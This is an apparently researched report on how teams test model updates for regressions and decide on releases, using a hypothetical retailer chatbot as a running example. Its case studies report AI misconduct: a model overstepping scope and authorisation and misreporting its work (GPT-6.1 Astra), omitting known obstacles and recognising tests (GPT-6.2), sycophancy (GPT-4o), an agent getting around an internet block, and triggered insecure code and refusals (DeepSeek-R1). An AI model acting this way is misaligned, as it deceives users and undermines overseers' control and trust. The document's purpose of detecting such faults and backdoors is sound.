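The clearest example of a behaviour that disappeared and came back is in a study of code generation. Jacopin (2026), in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, asked language models to write a priority queue in Python. The prompt contained 64 doctests, which are examples with expected results, written in a function's documentation, that Python can run as tests. A programmer would normally want the model's output to keep the doctests along with the code.

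Claude Haiku is the smallest of Anthropic's three model tiers in the study. Haiku 3 kept all the doctests, Haiku 3.5 removed them all, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all.

A gate that counts test failures could easily miss this regression. Code without tests produces no test failures, so the count would fall to zero with Haiku 3.5. The gate would also have to check that the tests are still there. A related pattern appeared in Rust, where tests sit in a separate block. Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 wrote working code but left out all 28 tests, while Opus 4.6 kept all of them and passed.

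The case is based on a single programming task. It also shows that a test harness can introduce errors. Jacopin first measured one result as 88% with a custom script, but Python's doctest tool gave the correct figure of 100%.

An update that fixes a regression can still cause problems for some users. A team that had adopted Haiku 3.5 might have written a script to put the missing doctests back, and when the next upgrade restored them, that script would have duplicated them.

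### Separating intended from unintended change

A diff reports every difference between two versions, including the ones the developers wanted. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring how often the versions choose different types of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing a request to a person. It treats a difference as a reason to inspect the request, since the new outcome may be better. The measure cannot detect a change in an answer's content if the type of outcome stays the same.

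Suppose the retailer extends its returns deadline from 30 days to 45 and retrains the model on the new policy. If the answer key still has 30 days, the diff will count every correct new answer as a negative flip. This might account for some of the 80 flips. The team has to update the key, which is a harness change, and regrade the baseline.

An expected-change list handles such cases. Before the test, the team writes down which prompts should get a different answer and what the new answer should be. Afterwards it accepts those changes, investigates any that did not appear, and treats all other changes as unplanned. The list has to be specific. If an entry said only "refund answers may change", the team would accept the 35 refund losses as expected. With "answers about the deadline should now give 45 days", it would count them as unplanned.

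The opposite approach is to list what must stay the same. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen set of core tasks and past failures, which the team reruns after any change to the model, the prompts or the document search. These tests check for broken constraints, such as a weakened refusal, and ignore changes in wording. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) writes similar constraints as contracts with thresholds. In its example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, follow the required output format every time and produce no security violations.

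A small trial of these contracts, with 25 prompts on several Claude models, produced a case that was hard to classify. Given a prompt with missing data, Haiku 3.5 generated the requested file, while three other models returned an empty one because of security concerns. A security team might prefer the empty file, but a program waiting for the data would fail. A contract can resolve such a case only if someone anticipated it. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they set their thresholds by intuition and cannot guarantee that their prompts cover what matters.

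Severity classes, as in Alteron, are quick to apply because nobody has to read the individual cases. However, each class is assigned to a type of test, so a typo that makes the retailer's model misspell a street name would get the same class as one that makes it refund the wrong order.

People can judge individual cases, but there is little evidence on how well they do it with diffs. Hossain and colleagues gave eight engineers and researchers a finished Alteron report, and seven correctly named the relation that had blocked the release. With so few participants, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 47% to nearly 100%. The task tested whether they could read the report, which is easier than deciding whether the block was justified.

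Grading models can handle far more cases, but with larger errors. Sunkavalli found that two graders could differ in average severity by 219 points out of 1,000 even when their rankings of the essays matched human rankings about equally well. For all 12 models, the correlation with human scores was only 0.47 to 0.56. Asking the same grader several times made its scores more consistent but no more accurate. Calibrating the graders against human scores removed the overall difference in severity but not their disagreements about particular essays. These figures come from essay marking, and a yes-or-no question, such as whether the tested model issued a refund, should be easier to grade.

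A language model can also describe differences that nobody listed in advance. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) group prompts by topic and show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from each group. The model describes in one sentence how the two versions differ. A second model uses that description to score new answers without being told which version wrote them. The method keeps the description only if the scores separate the versions better than chance, after a correction for the number of descriptions tested.

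To check the method, the researchers instructed one copy of a model to adopt a particular persona, and repeated this four times for each of 36 personas. Every run produced at least one description that matched the planted persona, and on average 65% of the prompt groups in a run produced a match. The success rate is probably lower for subtle regressions than for these strong, deliberate changes. In a real comparison between a Llama model and a version trained on another model's reasoning, the accepted descriptions on the largest prompt set had an average ROC-AUC of 0.74. They captured real tendencies but were not enough to reliably identify the version from a single answer.

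Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that written comparisons of this kind perform about as well as methods based on sparse autoencoders, the feature-finding networks described earlier, which is useful for companies without access to a model's weights. Neither approach can determine whether the retailer wanted a change. Somebody who knows whether customers wanted fewer apologies still has to review a description such as "the new version apologises less".

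The team could also accept the candidate and send risky requests back to the old model. Sheng and Lu looked for signals that would identify those requests, such as low confidence or a large difference between the two versions' probabilities. Across five ordinary updates and six benchmarks, no signal was best everywhere. When they sent 10% of requests back to the old model in three trial cases, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, or three of that benchmark's 164 problems.

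The retailer could first rerun the flips to remove noise, then match the remaining changes against the expected-change list, and apply the hard limits to whatever is left. People would read the rest, with a language model grouping similar cases to save time. If the model also discarded cases, nobody would see the ones it discarded by mistake.

### What the prompts leave out

Pope and colleagues found that their method correctly reported nothing when a change affected only topics missing from its prompts, so such a change would still reach customers. *RADE* recommends testing each update on both the fixed set and a fresh set with a different mix of requests. The fresh set helps with new topics once somebody collects examples of them.

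A random sample can contain too few prompts from a small group of users to reveal a regression that affects only them. If 0.5% of the retailer's customers write in Welsh, a random sample of 2,000 prompts will contain about ten in Welsh. A candidate that newly fails a fifth of them will add two negative flips to a list of 80, and no significance test will detect them. At 50,000 conversations a month, the same fault would affect about 50 conversations. The team has to add extra prompts for such groups and report their results separately.

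Long conversations make two versions harder to compare. After the first reply, the customer responds to what the model said, so versions that answer differently then receive different inputs. The team can replay a recorded conversation and compare only the next reply, which keeps the inputs equal but doesn't show how the conversation would have gone with the candidate's own replies. The team can also have a simulated customer talk to each version and compare the outcomes. This is more realistic, but the results vary more, so the team needs more conversations to detect the same loss.

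A small regression can become a large one when an agent acts over many steps. If a task takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and each step independently works 99% of the time, the agent completes 82% of tasks. At 98% per step, it completes 67%. A one-point loss on single replies, which many gates would accept, could therefore lower the task completion rate by 15 points. Sheng and Lu leave changes to agent software and system prompts for future work.

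The exact comparison of tool calls described earlier becomes difficult over many steps, because two good runs may look up an order and a delivery in a different sequence, and a strict diff would flag both steps. The retailer could instead compare the end results and search the log for actions that should never occur, such as a refund that the agent issues and then reverses.

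## Reports from deployed models and release decisions

Researchers who study regressions usually choose the update themselves and know roughly what to look for. A company that serves a model to the public has neither advantage, and it rarely publishes what its tests missed. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 are publicly documented in more detail than most.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI began rolling out an updated version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's review.

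OpenAI had combined several changes into one update, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a reward signal, so that training made highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Users sometimes rate an answer highly because it agrees with them. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

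OpenAI's review had four parts.

| Check | What it covers | What happened in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers said that it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions about subjects such as suicide and health | No launch test for sycophancy |
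| User test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |

OpenAI launched the update, which had good results, even though some experienced testers had vague misgivings about it. The company cited positive signals from users, and later called the launch the wrong decision. It does not say who made the decision, and it does not report the scores, the number of testers or the size of the user test.

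The user test was weaker evidence than it looked because one of its measures was thumbs ratings, which the update's training had rewarded the model for earning. Good ratings could show that the training had worked, but not that users were better off. The retailer would have the same problem if it gave the candidate to some customers and compared satisfaction scores, because a model that grants refunds it should refuse would probably score very well.

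A behavioural diff could have exposed the change, but only with prompts that invite the model to agree with something false. Suppose the retailer writes 100 prompts in which a customer confidently gives the wrong returns deadline. If the baseline accepts the wrong deadline in 10 of them and the candidate in 25, there might be 18 new errors and 3 new successes. Two equally good versions would produce a split that uneven about once in 700 comparisons. The retailer therefore doesn't need thousands of prompts to detect a shift of that size, but somebody has to think of testing for the behaviour, as OpenAI's testers had partly done.

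OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this so quickly only because it still had that version intact.

The company then promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the user test looks good and the only evidence of a problem is a proxy measure or a tester's judgement. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and consider an extra trial phase with volunteers. Because it had not announced this update in advance, it said it would announce even subtle ones in future.

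Blocking launches on a tester's judgement can delay good updates. OpenAI does not say how often its testers had doubts about updates that turned out fine, so outsiders cannot estimate how many the new rule would delay. A less burdensome rule for the retailer would be to let a tester's doubt trigger a review. The team would hold the candidate for a day, the tester would describe the suspected behaviour, and somebody would write 50 or 100 prompts to test both versions for it.

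### Faults outside the model file

OpenAI's update changed the model itself, so a better set of prompts could have caught the problem before launch. In August and early September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models gave worse answers because of three faults in the systems that run them, rather than a change to the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes these faults in unusual detail.

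Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and sells access both directly and through Amazon and Google. From 5 August, its routing software sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long ones. At first, this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

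On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers. The servers then occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so a few users who asked a question in English found a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. The fault affected two Opus models for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight. Anthropic does not report what share of requests it affected.

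The third fault was in the code that chooses the next token from among the most probable ones. Parts of Anthropic's calculation ran at different numerical precision and could rank different tokens highest, which sometimes dropped the best token from the list. The company had worked around one form of this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. Removing the workaround exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the top tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain models and numbers of simultaneous requests. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could also change the result. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Claude Haiku 3.5, suspected it on Opus 3, and never reproduced it on Sonnet 4.

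None of these faults altered the weights. If Anthropic had compared the hash of each model file with the approved one, every hash would have matched. A full behavioural diff before release would also have found nothing, because the routing error and the new code were introduced after release. A gate that also hashed the serving software and its settings would have forced a new test on 25 August. The gate would still have missed the routing error unless the test requests went through the same load balancer as customers' requests.

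Anthropic checked such changes by running benchmarks and safety evaluations, having engineers try the system, and deploying to small "canary" groups before wider release. The evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still finishes the task. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The company concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

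In early September, Anthropic told users that the first fault affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, according to a notice quoted in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025). The later account adds that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. These statements can both be true, because if each request has a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who makes 45 requests has a 30% chance of being affected at least once. The routing also tended to keep a conversation on the same server, so some users got many bad answers in a row while most got none. A company that watches only the average share of bad requests will underestimate how many of its customers have noticed.

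### Comparing the live service with the approved model

To find such faults, a team has to test the service customers use and compare it with a copy of the approved weights on a server the team controls. Anthropic now runs quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and has developed more sensitive ones that can distinguish a working set-up from a broken one.

An ordinary pass rate is a poor measure for this purpose. If the wrong server makes an extra 10% of answers fail, the overall pass rate falls by 1.6 percentage points when 16% of requests go to that server, and by 0.08 points when 0.8% do. With the random flips assumed earlier for two runs of the same model, the retailer's 2,000 prompts give a 95% interval of about 0.8 points either way. That would reveal the fault at its worst, but the team would need about 210,000 prompts to narrow the interval to 0.08 points.

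Searching for the symptom works better. A Thai character in a reply to an English question is almost always a fault, and a program can check all 50,000 of the retailer's monthly conversations for one using almost no computing time. Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Again, this method only works if somebody already knows the symptom.

A more general test compares probabilities. The team picks short prompts for which the approved weights give one next token a probability of 99.9% or more, and sends each prompt to the live service. The service should then very rarely return a different token. If it drops the most probable token in 1% of requests, 299 requests give a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. The test needs no grader. If a supplier reports token probabilities, the team can compare them directly and needs fewer requests.

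Test requests have to look like real traffic. The sampling fault appeared only with certain numbers of simultaneous requests, so an overnight test with little traffic might have missed it every time. Because the routing kept follow-up requests on one server, 1,000 questions in a single conversation would have tested little more than that server. With 0.8% of conversations misrouted, the team would need about 373 separate conversations for a 95% chance that at least one was misrouted.

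Perfect agreement is too strict a standard, because even a correct repair changes some outputs. Anthropic notes that its own repair may slightly alter which tokens fall near the cut-off for selection. The team should first compare two healthy servers and set its limit from the differences between them, as it does when it runs the baseline against itself. A company that rents a closed model has no reference weights to use in such comparisons. It can record the service's answers while it is working properly and compare later answers with those, but it cannot tell whether a change comes from a new model or from a fault in the old one.

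### Political words and insecure code

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when its system prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released the model with open weights in January 2025, so CrowdStrike could run the model itself, without any filter that DeepSeek's app might apply.

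The test worked as a trigger probe. CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security and ran each with a plain system prompt and with 120 variations that named a type of organisation, a place or group, or both. These details were irrelevant to the tasks, so a model that did not associate them with code security should have done equally well with all of them. CrowdStrike sent every prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. A second language model graded each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

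DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt had no added words, and in 27.2% when the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, whereas the Western models in the test almost always complied.

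The Tibet figure is less certain than it looks. Each variation had 250 answers. If the baseline had the same number and all the answers were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, but a Bonferroni correction for 120 variations would require a p-value below 0.0004. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several additions but does not name the test or mention a correction. It also singles out this example in a list where the largest increase was "up to 50%", so the figure probably overstates the effect, as does the figure for the worst-looking topic in a diff.

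More data supports the broader finding. The 121 configurations fit a design in which 13 named organisations appeared alone and 12 other contexts (one blank) were each paired with nine places or groups (one blank). If that was the design, CrowdStrike had about 3,000 answers for Tibet and as many for the Uyghurs, enough to reliably detect a difference of two or three percentage points. The published account does not give the pooled rates for either.

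The grading model may have introduced errors. A human scored 85 randomly chosen answers, and the model agreed about which ones were vulnerable 91% of the time. If its mistakes were unrelated to the added words, they would mostly hide a real difference. But code written for a Tibetan organisation may contain the word "Tibet", and a grader that marks such code more harshly would create a false difference. Only about eight of the 85 answers would have mentioned Tibet, too few to check for this bias. CrowdStrike could settle the question by removing the names before grading, or by using a program such as CodeQL, whose results don't depend on who the customer is.

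There are at least three possible explanations for the result, if it is real. DeepSeek could have planted the behaviour, though CrowdStrike considers this unlikely. CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to follow the party's values may have taught it to associate these words with something bad, and that this association affected its code, but says it lacks the information to determine the cause. A third explanation is that the model has seen little code for organisations in Tibet and does worse in any unfamiliar setting. A politically neutral but equally obscure place would have been a good control for this, but CrowdStrike's list, which includes the United States, Hong Kong and Taiwan, doesn't have one.

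The refusals are easier to explain, since training to avoid certain subjects would account for them. In its visible reasoning, the model sometimes described Falun Gong as sensitive, planned the code in detail, and then replied with a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike was running the bare weights, so the refusal had to come from the model itself. The refusals also make the security figures harder to interpret. The rate of vulnerable code for Falun Gong was calculated only from the answers the model gave, and these may not cover the same mix of tasks as the answers they are compared with.

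In a follow-up, the model built a complete website for a Uyghur community group but left the whole site open, including the administrator's page. CrowdStrike repeated this several times and found severe flaws every time. A football fan site had milder flaws. The two requests differed in more than the political words, though, and the account includes no error rates for the football site.

The effect is weak for a backdoor, with an attack success rate of 27.2% and a false trigger rate of 19%. The Microsoft scanner's doubling rule for insecure code would not flag the model even if the scanner were given the right trigger words. The result looks more like a natural trojan, but a company in Tibet would get worse code whether or not anyone planted the effect.

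No release decision followed, since the model had been public for ten months. CrowdStrike advises companies to test coding assistants in the setting where they will use them. *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, had already classed September press reports of the tests as an incident because flawed code is a realised harm. The entry called the intent speculative.

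The retailer could run the same kind of check before it adopts any downloaded model, by giving the model refund requests that differ only in the customer's town and comparing the decisions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% in a single comparison, it would need about 410 independent answers with the suspect word and 410 without it. For a trigger that nearly always works, 50 tries are enough.

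### A release that OpenAI stopped

In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision on 28 September, and most of the public information comes from its interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

According to Jain, as quoted by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" and also fell short in how it told users about the work it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that, according to Jain, the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the article does not identify.

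The remaining details come from other outlets' retellings of the newspaper's account. The model sometimes continued a task without asking the user for permission, and it did not always accurately report what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says it also used external tools when this was unsafe. None of the retellings gives a rate, a number of test cases, a threshold or the names of the people who made the decision. Some also mention an incident on 20 September, in which an OpenAI agent got around a block on internet access during training, but OpenAI told reporters that this was a different model.

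Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the candidate was less prone than its predecessor to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. The two changes may well be connected, because a model that keeps working past obstacles will sometimes bypass one that the user intended. Under a gate based only on task completion, the candidate would have counted as an improvement.

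After its agents attacked the Hugging Face repository in July, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. According to OpenAI's 3 September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI has not said whether this test was one of the two evaluations that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

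If the earlier model never overstepped in the test, its successor can only match it or do worse. Suppose the test has 100 cases and the new model oversteps in three of them. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.25, so a rule that blocks only statistically significant losses would let the model through, while a limit of zero would stop it. A non-inferiority rule could give either result, depending on its margin. Outsiders can't tell which kind of rule OpenAI applied, or whether it had fixed one before the test.

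OpenAI did have some kind of formal stopping point. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra lists a blocking alignment evaluation before staff may use such a model internally. This fits the May 2025 promise, although the shelving came later, after the company had planned a public launch.

OpenAI said that it would look for the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model. Its smaller models continued on schedule. OpenAI's release list dates GPT-6.1 Sol to 29 September, the day after the news broke, and GPT-6.1 Terra to 26 October. GPT-6.1 Astra is not listed up to early November. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports the company's claim that Terra stays within scope and discloses obstacles more reliably than GPT-5.6 Terra. That may be an easy comparison, because if the older Terra overstepped nearly as often as GPT-5.6 Sol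 did, a new model could improve on it considerably and still do worse than GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI launched the next Astra model, GPT-6.2, on 17 November with a report on its safety tests, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to the report's summary, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller sibling performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. OpenAI released both models despite finding that they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about when they reported on their work.

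That looks close to one of the faults that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The two decisions could still be consistent, because the faults may have differed in size and leaving out an obstacle is not the same as misreporting an action. Checking this would require both models' rates on the same test and the margin OpenAI was willing to accept, but no figures for GPT-6.1 Astra are public.

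The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, equal scores can hide worse behaviour in ordinary use. thezvi therefore argues that similar scores on such evaluations mean OpenAI is losing ground. That may be too strong, since recognising a test does not always change a model's answers, but the possibility that it does is a good reason for a gate to include requests from real traffic.

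### Why these reports give no failure rate

None of the organisations in these four cases reports how many updates it tested, held or rejected over the same period. OpenAI mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but not how many candidates it rejected. Published failures alone do not show how often releases fail. If two companies each report two failed releases in a year, but one made 10 releases and the other 200, their failure rates are 20% and 1%.

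The companies also choose what to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about faults that users had already complained about in public, and Anthropic says it does not usually share so much technical detail. Both companies investigated themselves, and outsiders cannot check their accounts of the causes. CrowdStrike had no stake in DeepSeek-R1, but it sells security products and had an interest in a striking result. No one can find out what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done if OpenAI had released it, so even a sound decision to stop a release cannot be proved right.

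The public is far more likely to learn about faults that appear in ordinary use than about hidden ones. Millions of people could see that ChatGPT had started flattering its users, and a Thai word in an English answer is easy to notice. Customers would not complain about a backdoor if none of them typed its trigger. The absence of backdoors from these reports therefore adds little support to Reese and colleagues' statement that hidden triggers are not currently being seen in practice.

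No backdoor probe blocked a production release in any of the four cases. The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra concerned permission and honest reporting and, as far as anyone has disclosed, involved no hidden trigger. CrowdStrike's probes came closest in design, but they tested a model that anyone could already download. A probe may still have blocked a release without public knowledge, since a company that found a trigger in a candidate could retrain the model and keep the finding secret to avoid warning the attacker.

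## Who approves a release and on what record

OpenAI launched the April 2025 update to GPT-4o despite some testers' misgivings, and did not say who made that decision. A release gate can leave the decision to a program that compares numbers, to a named person, or to a program first and then a person. The documentation of common promotion tools shows how far they can enforce these arrangements.

### What promotion software enforces

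TensorFlow Extended is an open-source toolkit from Google for training and deploying models. Its Evaluator component runs the candidate model and a baseline on the same dataset and compares their scores with thresholds that the developers have set. According to TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component*, the Evaluator "blesses" a candidate that meets the thresholds, which allows another component, the Pusher, to send the model into production.

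The example in the documentation sets two thresholds for accuracy. The absolute threshold requires a score of at least 0.5. The change threshold lets accuracy fall by no more than one ten-billionth from the baseline, which in practice means it can't fall at all, even by chance. If 8.5% of grades change, as in the retailer's earlier comparison, a candidate exactly as good as the baseline would fail about 47% of the time. A team that copied the change threshold would soon be tempted to loosen it, and would do better to start with a margin it can defend.

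On the first run there is no baseline, so the Evaluator ignores the change threshold. A company that has just downloaded a model would be testing it only against the 0.5 threshold. On later runs, the baseline in the example is the most recently blessed model, which may not be the one in service. If the Evaluator blesses the retailer's April candidate and a manager then refuses to deploy it, the Evaluator will still compare the May candidate with the April one unless somebody corrects the baseline.

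A gate also needs a rule for missing results. A user report reproduced by the software company Lightrun describes an Evaluator that had no thresholds and recorded no verdict. The user thought it should have blessed the model, which had failed no checks. Blessing a model by default may be convenient in development, but in a release gate a missing verdict should block promotion. Otherwise an engineer could pass any candidate by deleting the thresholds.

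TensorFlow lets developers set absolute and relative change thresholds together, which is useful for rare failures. If wrong refunds rise from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the absolute change is only 0.2 percentage points, but the rate has tripled. MLflow, another open-source tool, defines its change thresholds as the minimum improvement a candidate must show. A team that retrains a model to remove a customer's private data may accept unchanged scores, so it would have to leave that threshold out.

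A model registry is a catalogue of versions with a status for each. In Amazon's SageMaker registry, a new version can stay at "PendingManualApproval" until someone changes it to "Approved" or "Rejected". AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model* explains that a pipeline can also make this change without a person. Approval starts deployment if the company has set up a rule for it. With Amazon's project templates, changing a version from "Rejected" to "Approved" also starts deployment, so anyone who can edit the status can deploy a rejected version.

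HKU SPACE's *Build an Amazon SageMaker Model Registry approval and promotion workflow* describes a stricter set-up. The system emails a link to an approver, who has to log in and belong to an approver group. The first approval covers only the development environment. The login and group checks prove that an authorised person clicked the link, but not that they read the test results.

Software can therefore compare scores, check identities and start or withhold a deployment, but people still choose the prompts, the thresholds and the approvers. None of these tools is described as testing for backdoors by default, but the retailer could add its triggered prompts as a separate group and set the limit for unauthorised refunds to zero.

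### Bank guidance before and after April 2026

US bank regulators published detailed guidance on approving models in 2011 (copy from FDIC, 2024). Under this guidance, the people who validate a model should generally have no stake in whether it passes, and they need explicit authority to challenge its developers. A bank should reject a model whose faults are too severe to fix. If the faults are significant but fixable, the bank should keep the model out of use or allow it only under very tight constraints. The guidance also recommends testing an adjusted model and the original against real outcomes. If the adjusted version does no better, it probably needs more work before it replaces the original.

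In April 2026 the regulators replaced this text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the principle of "effective challenge", criticism from experts independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get a model changed. It drops both the instruction to reject a badly flawed model and the side-by-side test of the adjusted and original versions. A bank will not face supervisory criticism just for ignoring the guidance, but regulators can still act against unsafe practices.

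The new guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI. The accompanying bulletin from the regulator of national banks, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), describes these models as "novel and rapidly evolving" and announces a forthcoming request for information about them. A bank that ran the retailer's chatbot would have to rely on its general risk management. The regulators knew about poisoning, because an OCC report quoted by the law firm Goodwin (2026) lists it among the governance challenges of advanced AI.

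OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) partly filled the gap in November with a framework for the agency's own examiners. ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) The framework imposes no new requirements on banks. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the framework acknowledges that validating a model once may not be enough if updates, prompts or a supplier's modifications change its behaviour. This supports testing every monthly version, but Steptoe's account mentions no test for hidden triggers. The security threat it names is prompt injection, where somebody hides instructions in text the model reads.

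### Planned changes to medical devices

A medical device manufacturer generally needs to submit a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a software change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*. For a model retrained every month, that could mean twelve applications a year. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer can instead submit a plan that lists the changes it intends to make, describes how it will develop, validate and implement them, and assesses their impact. The FDA reviews this plan once, as part of the device's marketing application. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying again if it implements them "in accordance with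 the authorized plan", as Mondaq puts it.

Acceptance criteria are part of the validation method, so the manufacturer commits to them before the new version exists. It cannot quietly relax them after a bad result, because the authorisation doesn't cover a version that fails the plan's test. The authorisation also doesn't cover changes that the plan doesn't describe.

The retailer could write a similar plan. Monthly retraining on recent conversations would be a planned change, and each candidate would go through the ordinary gate. A new base model, or a new tool that lets the chatbot issue larger refunds, would require a fresh review of the prompts and limits. But poisoned conversations could introduce a backdoor during the monthly retraining, and without trigger probes, the poisoned version could meet all of the plan's conditions.

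### Developers' own rules, the EU and the security agencies

The largest AI developers have written rules for models that may be dangerously capable. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and the board may reverse the decision. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 gave the decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. The chief executives who decide under these rules also have an interest in launching, an interest that the 2011 bank guidance was meant to avoid in validators.

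Anthropic's 2025 policy also compared each new model with the last one to receive a full assessment. It called for a new full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with training efficiency, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. These triggers are sensible for measuring dangerous capabilities but would be poor for detecting backdoors, because poisoning a few hundred training examples takes almost no extra computing.

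The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to take appropriate measures to prevent and detect the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components. It does not set a particular test. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial, which resembles the FDA's approach. The retailer's chatbot would probably not be high-risk. The EU's separate code of practice, mentioned earlier, covers significant updates to the most capable general-purpose models.

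In the United States, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning describes backdoor poisoning and defences against it but sets no pass mark for a release. The NSA guidance described at the start, produced with the cybersecurity agency CISA and other partners, leaves operators to decide what security results are acceptable.

| Rules | Test for backdoors | Comparison with an earlier version |
|---|---|---|
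| US bank guidance, 2011 | None named | Adjusted and original models against real outcomes |
| US bank guidance, 2026 | None named | Benchmarking against other models, as one option |
| FDA change plans | None named in the FDA's summary | Implied by the impact assessment |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | No trigger test required | No behavioural diff required |
| Anthropic's policy, 2025 | No trigger test required | Used to decide when a full assessment is due |
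| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Measures against poisoning, but no set test | Used to decide whether a modification is substantial |
| NSA guidance | Security evaluation after each update | Full re-evaluation, with limits set by the operator |

No published survey seems to show how many organisations run trigger probes or behavioural comparisons before a release, or how often managers approve a model that failed a gate. The OCC report quoted by Goodwin says only that industry approaches to validating advanced AI "are evolving".

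### The sign-off record

The retailer's first April candidate lost 15 points on refunds, more than the allowed margin of 4, so the software rejects it without a meeting. The engineers find that the month's conversations include several hundred goodwill refunds from a courier strike. They remove those conversations, retrain the model and submit a second candidate.

The second candidate newly passes 62 of the 2,000 fixed prompts and newly fails 58. Among the 200 refund prompts, it newly passes seven and newly fails seven. The one odd result from the trigger probes is that the refund-checking program flags 2 of 50 replies to requests containing a suspect string, and none of the replies to the same requests without it.

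| Item | Entry for the second April candidate |
|---|---|
| Candidate | Hashes of the weights, tokenizer, system prompt, sampling settings and serving software |
| Baseline | Hashes of the March version, rerun on the same server |
| Test materials | Prompt set 6, second use this month; probe list 14; harness 3.2; version of the grading model |
| Thresholds | Signed on 1 April, before the first run |
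| All 2,000 prompts | +0.2 points (−0.9 to +1.3); margin 1 point; pass |
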